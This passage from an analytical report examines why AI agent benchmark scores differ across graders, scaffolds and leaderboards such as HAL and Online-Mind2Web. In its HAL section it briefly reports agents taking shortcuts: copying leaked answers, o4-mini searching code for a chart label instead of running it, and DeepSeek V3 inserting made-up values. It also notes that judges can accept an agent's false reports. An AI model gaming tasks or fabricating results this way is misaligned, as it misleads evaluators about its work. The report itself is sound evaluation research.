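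Results on a second benchmark make the setup seem the most likely cause. Online-Mind2Web is a newer set of 300 tasks on live websites, with an automatic judge called WebJudge. *An Illusion of Progress?* reports a WebJudge score for the Operator product that academic researchers measured themselves. Microsoft's researchers also ran computer-use-preview on Online-Mind2Web, and both groups used OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge's model.

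| Benchmark and judge | Operator | API model in Microsoft's setup | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 87.0% (OpenAI) | 70.9% | 16.1 |
| Online-Mind2Web, WebJudge with o4-mini | 58.3% (*An Illusion of Progress?*) | 42.9% | 15.4 |

The API model scored below Operator by almost the same amount on both benchmarks, although OpenAI measured Operator only on WebVoyager. If OpenAI had inflated that score, the gap should have been noticeably larger on WebVoyager than on the other benchmark. The similarity could be a coincidence, and websites changed in the months between the tests, but it is still good evidence that Microsoft's setup or the API version of the model caused most of the 16.1-point gap.

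Microsoft's 70.9% also doesn't confirm Emergence AI's similar 68.6%, because GPT-4o graded Microsoft's run and people graded Emergence AI's. If GPT-4o marked 30% of failed attempts as successes in Microsoft's run too, human graders would have given the API model about 58%.

Later papers have chosen between the available scores for Operator without much explanation. *Fara-1.5* (2026), on the successor to Fara-7B, compares its largest model's 89.3% on WebVoyager with OpenAI's figure of 87.0% for Operator and doesn't mention Microsoft's earlier figure of 70.9%. The new model leads Operator by 2.3 points on OpenAI's figure and by more than 18 on Microsoft's, so using OpenAI's was the more cautious choice.

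Bhathal and Gupta (2025) claim in *WebSight* that their agent, at 68.0% on WebVoyager, surpassed Operator, which they list at 61.0%. The 61.0% is much lower than the score OpenAI announced, but it nearly matches Operator's 61.3% on Online-Mind2Web, so they may have copied a score from the wrong benchmark. Their own 68.0% comes from 50 tasks and has a standard error of 6.6 points. By OpenAI's figure, WebSight is 19 points behind Operator instead of 7 points ahead.

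### Six agents graded by people

In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues introduced Online-Mind2Web because they doubted that agents were as good as their WebVoyager scores implied. They first wrote a simple agent that enters one Google query and opens a returned link to look for the answer, without doing anything else on the site. On 100 WebVoyager tasks, it succeeded on 51%, so many tasks that were supposed to test navigation needed almost none.

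The new benchmark covers 136 websites. Xue and colleagues drew most of its tasks from an older collection, Mind2Web. They checked 650 Mind2Web tasks and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. They kept or adapted tasks that still worked and wrote 75 new ones. A task is easy if a person needs at most five steps, medium if they need six to ten, and hard if they need more. The simple search agent solved 22% of a sample of these tasks, including about half of the easy ones but only 3% of the hard ones.

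Xue and colleagues ran six agents from a specified starting page and told them not to use Google Search. At least two people graded each attempt, and a third settled disagreements. The earlier WebVoyager scores in the table come from the agents' developers, except the one for Claude Computer Use 3.5. Steel.dev attributes that score to Kura, which makes a competing agent and tested Claude on only 50 tasks.

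| Agent | Earlier WebVoyager score | Online-Mind2Web, graded by people | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 87.0% | 61.3% | 25.7 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | none | 56.3% | |
| SeeAct | none | 30.7% | |
| Browser Use | 89.1% | 30.0% | 59.1 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 56.0% (from Kura) | 29.0% | 27.0 |
| Agent-E | 73.2% | 28.0% | 45.2 |

The tasks, rules and often the graders changed between the reported WebVoyager scores and the later human evaluation, so the differences in scores don't measure how much the developers exaggerated. Operator's drop fits quite well with the later tasks being harder. It solved 83.1% of the 83 easy tasks, which is consistent with its 87.0% on WebVoyager given a standard error of about 4 points.

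Harder tasks are a weaker explanation for Browser Use's lower score. It solved 55.4% of the easy tasks, 33.7 points below its WebVoyager score, according to Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a leaderboard that collects scores from many sources. Losing access to Google probably hurt it, since Xue and colleagues found that most of the agents relied too heavily on keyword searches, while Operator made better use of the sites' filters. The one-sided grading of Browser Use's WebVoyager attempts must also have contributed to the gap.

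Browser Use has one outside score on WebVoyager itself, and it is close to the developer's. TinyFish, which sells a competing agent, says an evaluator called Mersault measured 88.3% for Browser Use and 91.1% for TinyFish's own product. If the Browser Use score is right, most of the 59-point drop comes from the change of benchmark. But the score comes from TinyFish's marketing, and Mersault may have tested a newer and better version of Browser Use.

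SeeAct's result attracted the most attention. Xue and colleagues write that many recent agents underperformed this comparatively simple agent, which came out in early 2024, before most of the others. The scores support only the weaker claim that the newer agents were no better. SeeAct solved 92 tasks, compared with 90 for Browser Use, 87 for Claude Computer Use 3.5 and 84 for Agent-E, and each score has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points. SeeAct also comes from the same research group, which was therefore comparing its own agent with other people's.

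SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E are separately built scaffolds that all used GPT-4o in this test, and their scores were within 3 points of one another. The agents that did much better had newer or specially trained models. In several of the coding comparisons described earlier, by contrast, scaffolds made differences of 5 to 15 points.

### How automatic judges differ from people

Human grading is slow and expensive, so most developers use a language model as the judge. WebVoyager's judge doesn't receive the list of actions, so it may accept an agent's false report that it applied a filter. It can also miss the one important screenshot in a long attempt. Operator often produced more than 100 screenshots per attempt, and the judge agreed with human graders less often as attempts grew longer.

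WebJudge works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. The model describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. The model decides whether the attempt succeeded, using the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the full list of actions.

Unlike WebVoyager's judge, it ignores the agent's final answer. This makes it harder to fool, but it could also reject an attempt with the right answer if the selected screenshots didn't show that answer.

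On the Online-Mind2Web attempts, WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people 85.7% of the time on average, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model. Akkil and colleagues cite this work when they state that automatic evaluation of WebVoyager disagrees with people in 20% to 40% of cases. Xue and colleagues list somewhat lower disagreement for WebVoyager's judge, between 18% and 29% depending on the agent and the judge's model, and their figures come from Online-Mind2Web tasks. On WebVoyager's own tasks, which are easier, He and colleagues had found 14.7% disagreement.

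The agreement rate alone doesn't show how far a judge will move a score. A judge that disagrees with people on 15% of attempts could be 15 points too high, 15 points too low, or exactly right on average. What matters is whether the two kinds of mistake cancel out. For Operator's 300 attempts, the published rates make it possible to work out both:

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Judge's score | Human score |
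|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 20 | 29 | 58.3% | 61.3% |
| WebJudge with GPT-4o | about 43 | about 12 | 71.8% | 61.3% |

The two versions agree with people at similar rates, 83.7% and 81.8%, but one lowers Operator's score by 3.0 points and the other raises it by 10.5. Describing a score only as "graded by WebJudge" therefore omits a choice that changes Operator's score by 13.5 points. For this reason, the OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team that runs the official leaderboard, tells everyone to use o4-mini.

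Rosset and colleagues, at Microsoft and Browserbase, later reported that WebJudge accepted at least 22% of the failed attempts in their collection. Their own judge writes a list of specific criteria before it sees the attempt, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion. They say it accepts 1% to 8% of failures and agrees with people as often as people agree with one another. Microsoft uses this judge to select training data for its agents, so a test by another group would be useful, especially on agents whose developers did not help design the judge.

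Scores depend on how success is defined, even if the judge makes no mistakes. An agent may find the right hotel but stop at a login page, or book a restaurant through a different service from the one requested. Rosset and colleagues give one score for how well the agent worked and another for whether the user got what they wanted. An agent blocked by a login page can do well on the first and fail the second. WebVoyager's single score doesn't make this distinction, so two careful human graders could disagree about such cases.

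### Online-Mind2Web scores in 2026

The OSU NLP Group keeps one leaderboard for human grading and another for automatic grading. Outside annotators now do the human grading for a fee and usually return results within a few days. Steel.dev ranks both kinds of score together with scores from developers' own judges. The table gives some of Steel.dev's entries from April 2026, along with the result for the largest *Fara-1.5* model.

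| System | Score | Grader | Source of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use Cloud | 97.0% | Browser Use's own AI judge | Developer |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.0% | A model that reads screenshots | Developer |
| Agent Browser Protocol with Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.53% | Not stated | Developer |
| TinyFish | 90.0% | Not stated | Developer |
| Navigator (Yutori) | 78.7% | People | Developer |
| Fara1.5-27B | 72.3% | WebJudge with o4-mini | Developer |
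| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | People | Yutori |
| Operator | 61.3% | People | Xue and colleagues |

The four highest scores have no human grading listed. They may still be accurate, since agents improved a great deal between early 2025 and 2026, and two of the four developers published all their task results. The score for one of these two agents, Agent Browser Protocol, falls between 271 successes out of 300 (90.33%) and 272 (90.67%), so it can't come from a single run of 300 tasks. Its developer must have left out some tasks or averaged several runs.

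Browser Use scored 30.0% in the first human evaluation and later reported a score of 97.0% itself. These two figures don't show how much of the rise comes from a better model, the company's commercial product or the new judge. According to Steel.dev, Browser Use built its judge with Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, while OpenAI used a judge based on screenshots, so the two companies' scores aren't directly comparable. OpenAI hasn't released the data behind its GPT-5.4 score. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard is one alternative to the developers' own figures, and its *Browser-Use* page lists runs of that agent with 14 models.

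Several systems have both a human score and a WebJudge score:

| Agent | People | WebJudge | People minus WebJudge, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% | 14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% | 11.7 |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 3.0 |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% | 13.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% | −4.3 |

WebJudge gave four of the five agents lower scores than people did, whereas WebVoyager's judge gave Fara-7B a higher score than people did. A developer can therefore get a lower score by choosing automatic grading. Most of the gaps between WebJudge's scores and human scores are larger than the 3.8-point average that Xue and colleagues measured in 2025. Human graders may have become more lenient, or WebJudge may reject more successes by newer agents.

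The choice of grader also changes the ranking. Claude 4.0 scored 6.0 points higher than Claude 4.5 with human graders but 11.6 points lower with WebJudge. Navigator leads Claude 4.5 by 23.7 points with human graders and by 5.4 with WebJudge. Apart from Operator's, the scores in this table come from Yutori, which makes Navigator and would benefit from the larger lead. Human grading is generally more trustworthy than WebJudge, but it deserves less trust when a developer arranges it for its own product and its competitors'.

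*Fara-1.5* avoids mixing graders on this benchmark. It compares Fara1.5-27B's 72.3% with the WebJudge scores of Navigator, Operator and Gemini, and Fara1.5-27B leads all three. Using Navigator's score from Steel.dev's ranking instead would put Fara1.5-27B 6.4 points behind Navigator rather than 7.6 points ahead. *Fara-1.5* also reports 83.4% for a system based on GPT-5.4, 9.6 points below OpenAI's score for the model. Microsoft's researchers built a different scaffold around GPT-5.4 and used WebJudge, and either could explain the gap.

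Scores from different years may not cover the same tasks. Xue and colleagues promised to replace outdated tasks with new ones of similar difficulty, and Microsoft's researchers updated time-sensitive tasks before testing. These updates keep the benchmark usable, but an evaluator can't run a 2026 agent under exactly the conditions Operator faced in 2025. Developers can still have people grade their recorded attempts. Browser Use and OpenAI could submit theirs to the OSU NLP Group's annotators, which would show how much their scores of 97.0% and 93.0% depend on the judges they chose.

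## The Holistic Agent Leaderboard: independent scores and errors found in them

A team led by Princeton University runs the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which tests models from several companies on the same agent benchmarks with the same software. The team has documented its own mistakes in detail, which makes HAL useful for studying how independent scores can be wrong.

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) describes 21,730 rollouts by nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000. The team encrypted the published rollouts so that web scrapers can't collect the answers.

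HAL's harness runs each agent as a Python function that takes a task and returns an answer. It starts a separate environment for each task and records every call to the model. Running hundreds of virtual machines at once cut evaluation time from weeks to hours. The LiteLLM library translates requests into the format each company's API requires, so the same scaffold can run every model.

### Why earlier results were hard to compare

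Kapoor and colleagues searched for earlier tests of their models on the nine benchmarks. They found only two benchmarks on which anyone had run four or more of the models in the same scaffold. Their list of earlier tests suggests that these were SWE-bench Verified and GAIA, a set of research questions for AI assistants. The count is slightly unfair to two of the other seven benchmarks, because HAL is itself their official leaderboard.

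When models are tested without a shared scaffold, the software around the model, a difference between their scores may come from the scaffolds. On TAU-bench Airline, the flight-booking part of that customer-service benchmark, Anthropic added instructions that told Claude 3.7 Sonnet how to use a planning tool, while OpenAI ran o4-mini with no custom tools or prompts. If Claude scored higher, the model, the planning tool or both could be responsible. Finding out would require running both models in both scaffolds, because testing more models, each in its own scaffold, would leave the same ambiguity.

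### Scores on 50 SWE-bench tasks

HAL tested the models on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a random sample of 50 tasks. With the SWE-agent scaffold, the models scored well below the figures their developers reported for the full benchmark. The developer figure for Claude Opus 4.1 comes from DeepLearning.AI.

| Model | Developer | HAL, 50 tasks | 95% interval for HAL's score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
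| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.5% | 54.0% | 40% to 68% | 20.5 |
| GPT-5 | 72.8% | 46.0% | 32% to 60% | 26.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.3% | 50.0% | 36% to 64% | 12.3 |

Chance could explain the gap for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reported score is inside the interval, but it is unlikely to explain the other two. The three gaps are not independent evidence, though, because all the models were tested on the same 50 tasks, and a sample that happened to be hard would lower every score.

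The setups also differed. The HAL runs used SWE-agent, while Anthropic gave its models bash and file-editing tools. HAL called GPT-5 through OpenAI's older API and ran it at medium reasoning effort, while OpenAI used high.

GPT-5's HAL score is low even compared with other outside results. With mini-SWE-agent, GPT-5 scored 65.0% on all 500 tasks, 19.0 points higher than on HAL's 50 tasks. OpenAI's tools and prompt can't explain this gap, since neither outside run used them. The gap is nearly three standard errors, so either the 50 tasks are unusually hard for GPT-5 or something in HAL's setup lowered its score.

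DeepSeek's R1 solved none of the 50 tasks with SWE-agent, although DeepSeek had reported 49.2% with Agentless. The whole run cost $4.16, which at HAL's listed price for R1 pays for fewer than 28,000 tokens per task. DeepSeek's V3 used about 190,000 per task in the same scaffold and solved 24%. R1's attempts probably ended almost at once, so its score is weak evidence of whether it can fix software. It may have failed to call SWE-agent's tools correctly, as a later version of R1 did in Epoch AI's old setup.

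Kapoor and colleagues also wrote a generalist scaffold that works on any benchmark. On the same 50 tasks, o3 scored 46% with SWE-agent and zero with the generalist scaffold. GPT-4.1 dropped from 44% to 2%, but Claude Opus 4.1 dropped only from 54% to 42%. They conclude that generalist scaffolds greatly reduce accuracy. That conclusion leaves out GAIA, where they ran the generalist scaffold with only some of the models and it beat the specialised research scaffold in six of nine comparisons, including by 28.4 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high reasoning effort.

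HAL's own figures have also changed. Princeton University's *HAL* website lists Claude Opus 4.1 at 68.0% in SWE-agent, up from 54.0%. This narrows the gap with Anthropic's figure from 20.5 points to 6.5, a difference that chance could produce on 50 tasks. On USACO, a set of 307 programming-contest problems, o4-mini at low effort scored 30.9% in the paper but 53.1% on the website.

The home page doesn't explain either change. HAL's tables show the best run for each model and scaffold, so extra runs can raise a score but never lower it. GPT-5's USACO score fell from 69.7% to 69.1%, so extra runs can't fully explain the changes. Anyone who cites a HAL score should say whether it comes from the paper or the website, and when they looked it up.

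### Browser Use and SeeAct

HAL ran Online-Mind2Web with both Browser Use and SeeAct. Changing the scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

| Model | Browser Use | SeeAct | SeeAct minus Browser Use, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high effort | 20.0% | 32.0% | 12.0 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 32.0% | 42.3% | 10.3 |
| o3, medium effort | 29.0% | 39.0% | 10.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 29.0% | 26.7% | −2.3 |
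| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 36.7% | −3.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.3% | 30.3% | −6.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38.3% | 28.3% | −10.0 |

Each score comes from a single run. If the runs are treated as separate samples, the standard error of a difference is about 4 points, so chance could explain the smaller differences but probably doesn't explain those of 10 points or more.

The two scaffolds had similar average scores, 32.2% for Browser Use and 33.4% for SeeAct, across the ten combinations of model and effort that HAL ran in both. But the choice of scaffold changes how models rank. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leads GPT-5 by 6.3 points with Browser Use and trails it by 14.0 points with SeeAct.

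Kapoor and colleagues observe that Claude models do better with Browser Use and OpenAI models do better with SeeAct. GPT-4.1 is an exception, scoring 6.0 points higher with Browser Use. The OpenAI models that did better with SeeAct are all reasoning models, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet at high reasoning effort scored 9.0 points higher with Browser Use, so reasoning can't fully explain the pattern either.

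A developer's own tools may suit a model better than either scaffold HAL used. In Xue and colleagues' earlier human evaluation, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 56.3% with Anthropic's computer-use tools, 18.0 points more than in HAL's Browser Use run. Differences in grading may explain part of the gap.

### Faults between the agent and the model

Some of the errors Kapoor and colleagues found were in the software that connects agents to models. The LiteLLM library identified reasoning models by matching their names against a pattern that covered only OpenAI's o-series, such as o3. It missed GPT-5 when that model came out, so evaluators couldn't set GPT-5's reasoning effort until the library was fixed. OpenAI also removed the `stop` setting when it released o3 and o4-mini, which broke scaffolds that relied on it.

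A scaffold may also hide rate-limit errors like those Epoch AI encountered when it compared hosts. If the scaffold neither retries the failed requests nor reports the errors, the evaluator sees a low score with no sign that errors lowered it.

Even when the effort setting works, its labels mean different things for different companies' models. LiteLLM gives Claude models 4,096 reasoning tokens at "high", while OpenAI does not disclose what its levels allow. In SWE-agent, o4-mini produced 7.27 million output tokens at low effort and 6.34 million at high, the reverse of what the labels suggest. The low-effort agent may have taken more steps, or the setting may not have worked as intended.

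These problems affect one of HAL's main findings. According to the abstract, higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. In fact, higher effort failed to improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons, and some of those 21 were ties. If effort had no effect, about half of the comparisons would show no improvement by chance, and more once ties are included. The data are therefore weak evidence that higher effort reduces accuracy.

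Hosting companies can also change a model without changing its name. On the day DeepSeek released R1-0528, Together AI began serving it under the name it had been using for R1. By default, OpenRouter could send one request to a host that stored the weights as 4-bit numbers and the next to a host that used 8-bit numbers. An evaluator who saw only the model's name would not know that its precision had changed during the run.

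Conflicting instructions caused another error. Agents on AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, are supposed to return a blank answer if they can't find the information, but the Browser Use scaffold's instructions were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models followed the scaffold's instructions and explained why they were declining, and the grader marked the explanation wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 also sometimes declined after finding enough information, because the task instructions were not to guess. It scored 7.3%, compared with 38.8% for o3, and part of that difference comes from how literally each model followed the instruction.

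Environment failures were also common. Agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a library that would not install, in 40% of failed attempts on CORE-Bench, 44% on SciCode and 56% on AssistantBench. These attempts might have failed anyway, since an agent that gets past a crash may still give the wrong answer. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they would have to replay the attempts from the point of failure to find out.

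The team is still finding errors. A notice dated 5 October 2026 on HAL's Online-Mind2Web page warns that the harness counted some API responses twice, so the costs and token counts for some models are exactly double the true figures. Accuracy scores are unaffected, but the error puts in doubt the paper's comparison of Claude Sonnet 4 in Browser Use, which cost $1,577, with GPT-5 in SeeAct, which cost $171, a ratio of about nine. If only one of those figures is doubled, the true ratio is under 5 if it is Claude Sonnet 4's and over 18 if it is GPT-5's.

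### What reading the rollouts revealed

The most serious fault in HAL's TAU-bench runs raised scores. HAL had used a "few-shot" agent from the benchmark's official code. This agent shows the model several solved examples before each task, and its file of examples included tasks from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after spending about $1,000 on the runs, and they discarded every result from that agent.

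A second outside run using the same official agent would not have exposed the leak, because the two evaluators would have got similar scores and appeared to confirm each other's results.

The team found the leak with Docent, a tool that used GPT-5 here to read rollouts and flag those that matched a written description. People checked 31 to 49 flagged rollouts on each of three benchmarks and agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. The team did not measure how many problems Docent missed. Docent also read only 2,184 rollouts, about a tenth of the total, so similar faults could remain in the rest.

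Discarding the leaked results left only the generalist scaffold for TAU-bench Airline, which suited at least one model poorly. In the paper, o4-mini at high effort scored 18.0%, 38 points behind Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The website now lists o4-mini at 56.0% with a different scaffold, TAU-bench Tool Calling, matching Claude 3.7 Sonnet's generalist score. With 50 tasks, a 38-point rise is far too large to be due to chance. Comparing OpenAI's own TAU-bench score for o4-mini with the 18.0% would have shown a large gap, caused mostly by HAL's choice of scaffold.

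Docent also flagged agents that took shortcuts. In eight cases on AssistantBench, an agent came across the benchmark's answer online, either in a research paper or in the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. That is about 2% of attempts, since HAL ran 12 model settings on 33 tasks each. Kapoor and colleagues describe three of the cases, and in two of them the agent carried on without using the answer. The effect on the average score must have been small, but with only 33 tasks, each copied answer adds about 3 points to that model's score.

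Agents also took shortcuts that did not depend on a leak. On CORE-Bench, where the agent is supposed to run a scientific paper's code, o4-mini searched the code for the label on a chart's axis instead of producing the chart. That label may well be correct, in which case the grader would give full credit for a result the agent never reproduced. DeepSeek V3 ran into errors, edited the script and inserted made-up values. Shortcuts like these can inflate independent scores as well as developers' scores.

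### Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench: 42%, 78% or 95%

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce published research. The agent receives the code behind a paper, installs its dependencies, runs it and answers questions about the results. HAL tests agents on 45 papers. Its scaffold for the benchmark, CORE-Agent, came from the benchmark's creators, several of whom also run HAL.

Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists CORE-Bench scores of 42.2% with CORE-Agent and 33.3% with the generalist scaffold. About a week after the leaderboard team released its results for the model, Kapoor (2025) announced a much higher score in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. The researcher Nicholas Carlini had told the team that Opus 4.5 did far better in Claude Code, especially after he fixed some grading errors. The team spent three days checking his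 results and then declared the benchmark solved.

| Scaffold | Grading | Score | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | Automatic | 42.2% | 19 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Automatic | 77.8% | 35 of 45 |
| Claude Code | Manual | 95.5% | 43 of 45, or 42 of 44 |

The 95.5% in the last row is ambiguous because 43 of 45 is 95.56%, which would normally round to 95.6%. The figure was either truncated or calculated with one task dropped. Either way, manual grading accepted seven or eight of the ten answers that the automatic grader had rejected. These errors affected about a sixth of the benchmark, though the update note on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *CORE-Bench Hard* page describes them as "a few grading errors".

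The new scaffold added 35.6 points and the corrected grading added 17.7. The split might differ if the grading were corrected first, but HAL lists no manual score for the CORE-Agent run to check this. If the grader was wrong on eight tasks, the scaffold added between 35.6 and 53.3 points. The lower figure assumes CORE-Agent also answered all eight correctly, which would raise its score to 27 of 45 (60.0%). The higher figure assumes it answered none of them correctly, which would leave its score at 42.2%. The scaffold was the larger cause in both cases.

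The grader may have been lowering all agents' scores for some time. In the paper's runs, the agents together had passed 35 of the 45 tasks, and none had passed the other ten. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code also passed 35 under automatic grading. If it failed the same ten, the grader had probably been rejecting correct answers on most of them from the start, and even a perfect agent would have scored only about 82%. The match could be a coincidence, but the published rollouts should make it easy to check.

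Claude Code did not help every model. On Holistic Agent Leaderboard's *Claude Code* page, Claude Sonnet 4 scores 46.7%, up from 28.9% in CORE-Agent, but Claude Opus 4.1 scores 42.2%, down from 51.1%. The drop for Opus 4.1 is only four tasks and could be noise. Still, whether Opus 4.1 or Opus 4.5 scores higher depends on the scaffold, since Opus 4.5 trails by 8.9 points in CORE-Agent and leads by 35.6 in Claude Code.

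The faulty grading was an error on the independent side. Using CORE-Agent was defensible because it let HAL compare Opus 4.5 with models it had already tested, but the resulting 42.2% was a very poor estimate of how well Opus 4.5 could reproduce research. If Anthropic had claimed 95% at the time, the outside score would have made an accurate claim look absurd. HAL publicly corrected the result within days, and Epoch AI's February 2026 upgrade was a similar correction.

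HAL's home page lists second-placed Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 62.2% with automatic grading only. The comparable score for Opus 4.5 is 77.8%, not its corrected 95.5%, until someone regrades both models in the same way.

### Newer models and untuned agents

HAL has stopped adding new models while the team works on measuring how reliably agents behave. Kapoor and colleagues had planned to keep testing updated models for two more years. The newest model among the top results on the home page is Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, so the leaderboard can't currently be used to check developers' claims about their 2026 models. The website covers 26,597 rollouts, more than the paper does.

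*The Open Agent Leaderboard* is a newer project with a similar aim. It tests five agents with five models on six benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, and ranks each pairing of agent and model. Its developers rewrote the benchmarks in a common format that separates the task, the background information and the permitted actions, so that every agent could attempt every benchmark. They warn that the new format is one reason their results may differ from those on the benchmarks' own leaderboards.

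Averaged over the six benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73% in OpenAI Solo, an agent built with OpenAI's software kit, 67% in Anthropic's Claude Code, and 66% and 62% in two other agents. The model therefore did not score highest in its own developer's agent, at least on this mix of tasks. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent, since open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones by 18 to 29 points on average.

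The project's developers also report that general-purpose agents matched or beat the best specialised systems on most of the six benchmarks, which seems to contradict HAL's finding that generalist scaffolds are less accurate. Newer models may depend less on specialised scaffolds. The comparison also uses the best result from several general agents on each benchmark, and the specialised systems may have used older models.

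*The Open Agent Leaderboard* tests its agents without tuning them for any benchmark. It cautions that its scores may differ from those reported by model developers, who often optimise the prompt and environment for each benchmark. A laboratory's reported score on any of the six benchmarks may therefore be higher.

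## Grading rules, disclosure and verified submissions

When the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's team corrected the grading of Claude Opus 4.5's CORE-Bench answers, the score rose by 17.7 points without rerunning the agent. Anyone can regrade results on other benchmarks in the same way if the agent's outputs were saved. Because the outputs stay the same, any change in the score comes from the grading.

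### The same outputs under different rules

Masters and colleagues rescored public outputs from six benchmarks. Five of the results are in the table, and SWE-bench Verified follows separately.

| Benchmark | What changed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, short programming exercises | How the program extracts and runs the answer | 0.6 |
| GPQA, multiple-choice science questions | How the program extracts the answer | 1.0 |
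| BrowseComp, web research questions | A fixed rule or a language model as the judge | 4.2 |
| tau-bench, customer service | Final database or list of tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench, machine-learning competitions | Beating the median entrant or winning a gold medal | 20.9 |

The MLE-Bench gap is the largest but the least troubling. The score is 34.2% when the agent has to beat the median entrant and 13.3% when it has to win gold. Winning gold is meant to be harder, so the difference will not mislead a reader who knows which rule applies.

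The tau-bench result is more serious because both graders are meant to measure whether the agent handled the customer's request correctly. One compares the final database with the expected one, and the other compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list. An agent that looks up an unnecessary record and then changes the right booking can pass the first grader and fail the second. Switching graders reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though the models' behavior had not changed.

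Checking the database seems closer to what a customer cares about, but it can pass an agent that does nothing. ddkang's *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken* reports that such an agent passes 38% of tau-bench's airline tasks, presumably because the right outcome in those tasks is an unchanged database. If HAL used the same grader, o4-mini's 18.0% with the generalist scaffold was less than half of what doing nothing would have scored.

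On SWE-bench Verified, Masters and colleagues compared two public submissions that used the same version of GPT-4o in different scaffolds. SWE-agent had submitted no patch (the agent's edit to the code) for 50 of the 500 tasks, and Agentless had submitted none for 4. Agentless led by 15.6 points when missing patches counted as failures and by 13.3 when they were left out. Those two gaps are possible only if SWE-agent solved between 116 and 120 tasks and Agentless solved 78 more. With 118 and 196, the calculation is:

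| Missing patches | SWE-agent | Agentless | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 118/500 = 23.6% | 196/500 = 39.2% | 15.6 |
| Left out | 118/450 = 26.2% | 196/496 = 39.5% | 13.3 |

Leaving out *m* of *N* tasks raises a score *s* by *sm*/(*N* − *m*), an increase of 2.6 points for SWE-agent and 0.3 for Agentless. The increase grows with the score: with 50 missing patches, an agent that solved 400 of 500 tasks would go from 80.0% to 88.9%.

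Counting missing patches as failures is the better default. An agent that gives up or runs out of budget has failed the task, and leaving such tasks out would inflate its score. For example, an agent that solved 300 of 500 tasks and submitted nothing for the 100 hardest would score 75% instead of 60%. If a patch is missing because a server crashed, the evaluator should rerun the attempt.

### Stricter grading of SWE-bench patches

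Passing the hidden tests doesn't prove that a patch fixes the bug. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared patches that SWE-agent wrote using GPT-4 with the programmers' original fixes. On SWE-bench Verified, 112 patches passed, for a score of 22.4%. Three of the researchers judged 14 of these patches incorrect and 11 incomplete. For another 37, the issue or its discussion already contained the solution. Removing all 62 left 50 patches, for a score of 10.0%.

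That drop combines the effects of weak tests and leaked solutions. A patch copied from the issue text still works, so accepting it is not a grading error, although it is weak evidence of the model's skill. Removing only the 25 incorrect or incomplete patches lowers the score to 17.4%, so weak tests explain 5.0 points of the drop and leaked solutions explain the other 7.4.

The same paper gives two corrected scores for the full SWE-bench set of 2,294 tasks: 3.97% in the abstract and 5.49% in the body, both down from 12.47%. The original score counts 286 tasks as solved, but the researchers reviewed only the 251 patches whose logs confirmed that every test had passed. They accepted 91, which gives 3.97%. Adding the 35 unreviewed patches gives 126, or 5.49%, so the two figures probably differ in whether they count those 35.

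In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) looked for weak tests by generating new ones. Their program gave GPT-4o the issue, the project's code and the original tests, asked it for additional tests, and ran these on both the original fix and the agent's patch. If the results differed, two of the researchers examined the case by hand.

One task from the plotting library seaborn was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The original test used data with x and y values missing at the same points. An agent's patch passed that test by removing missing values from the x and y lists separately. But when only an x value was missing, the lists ended up with different lengths and the function stopped with an error, which the new test caught.

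Yu and colleagues found inadequate tests in 26 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong.

The program that reads the test results also had bugs. Some Django tests print their results over two lines, and the program recorded a description such as "Regression for #9362" as the test's name. Such errors affected the lists of required tests for 271 of the 500 tasks, and correcting them exposed 79 wrong patches. The two methods together found 169 patches that should have failed.

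The effect on individual scores was small, but eleven of about 45 leaderboard entries (24.4%) changed rank. They lost an average of fewer than four solved tasks each, or about 0.75 points, which was enough to turn Amazon's lead over the coding agent devlo into a tie for first place.

Aleithan and colleagues rejected a much larger share of passing patches than Yu and colleagues did. The Aleithan method is stricter because a reviewer can call a patch incomplete if it omits a case that the original fix covers, even if no test shows a failure. Yu and colleagues counted only patches that failed a specific test, so they probably missed some faulty ones. They also sampled far more agents. The true effect for SWE-agent with GPT-4 may lie between the two estimates.

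### OpenAI's audit of the failures

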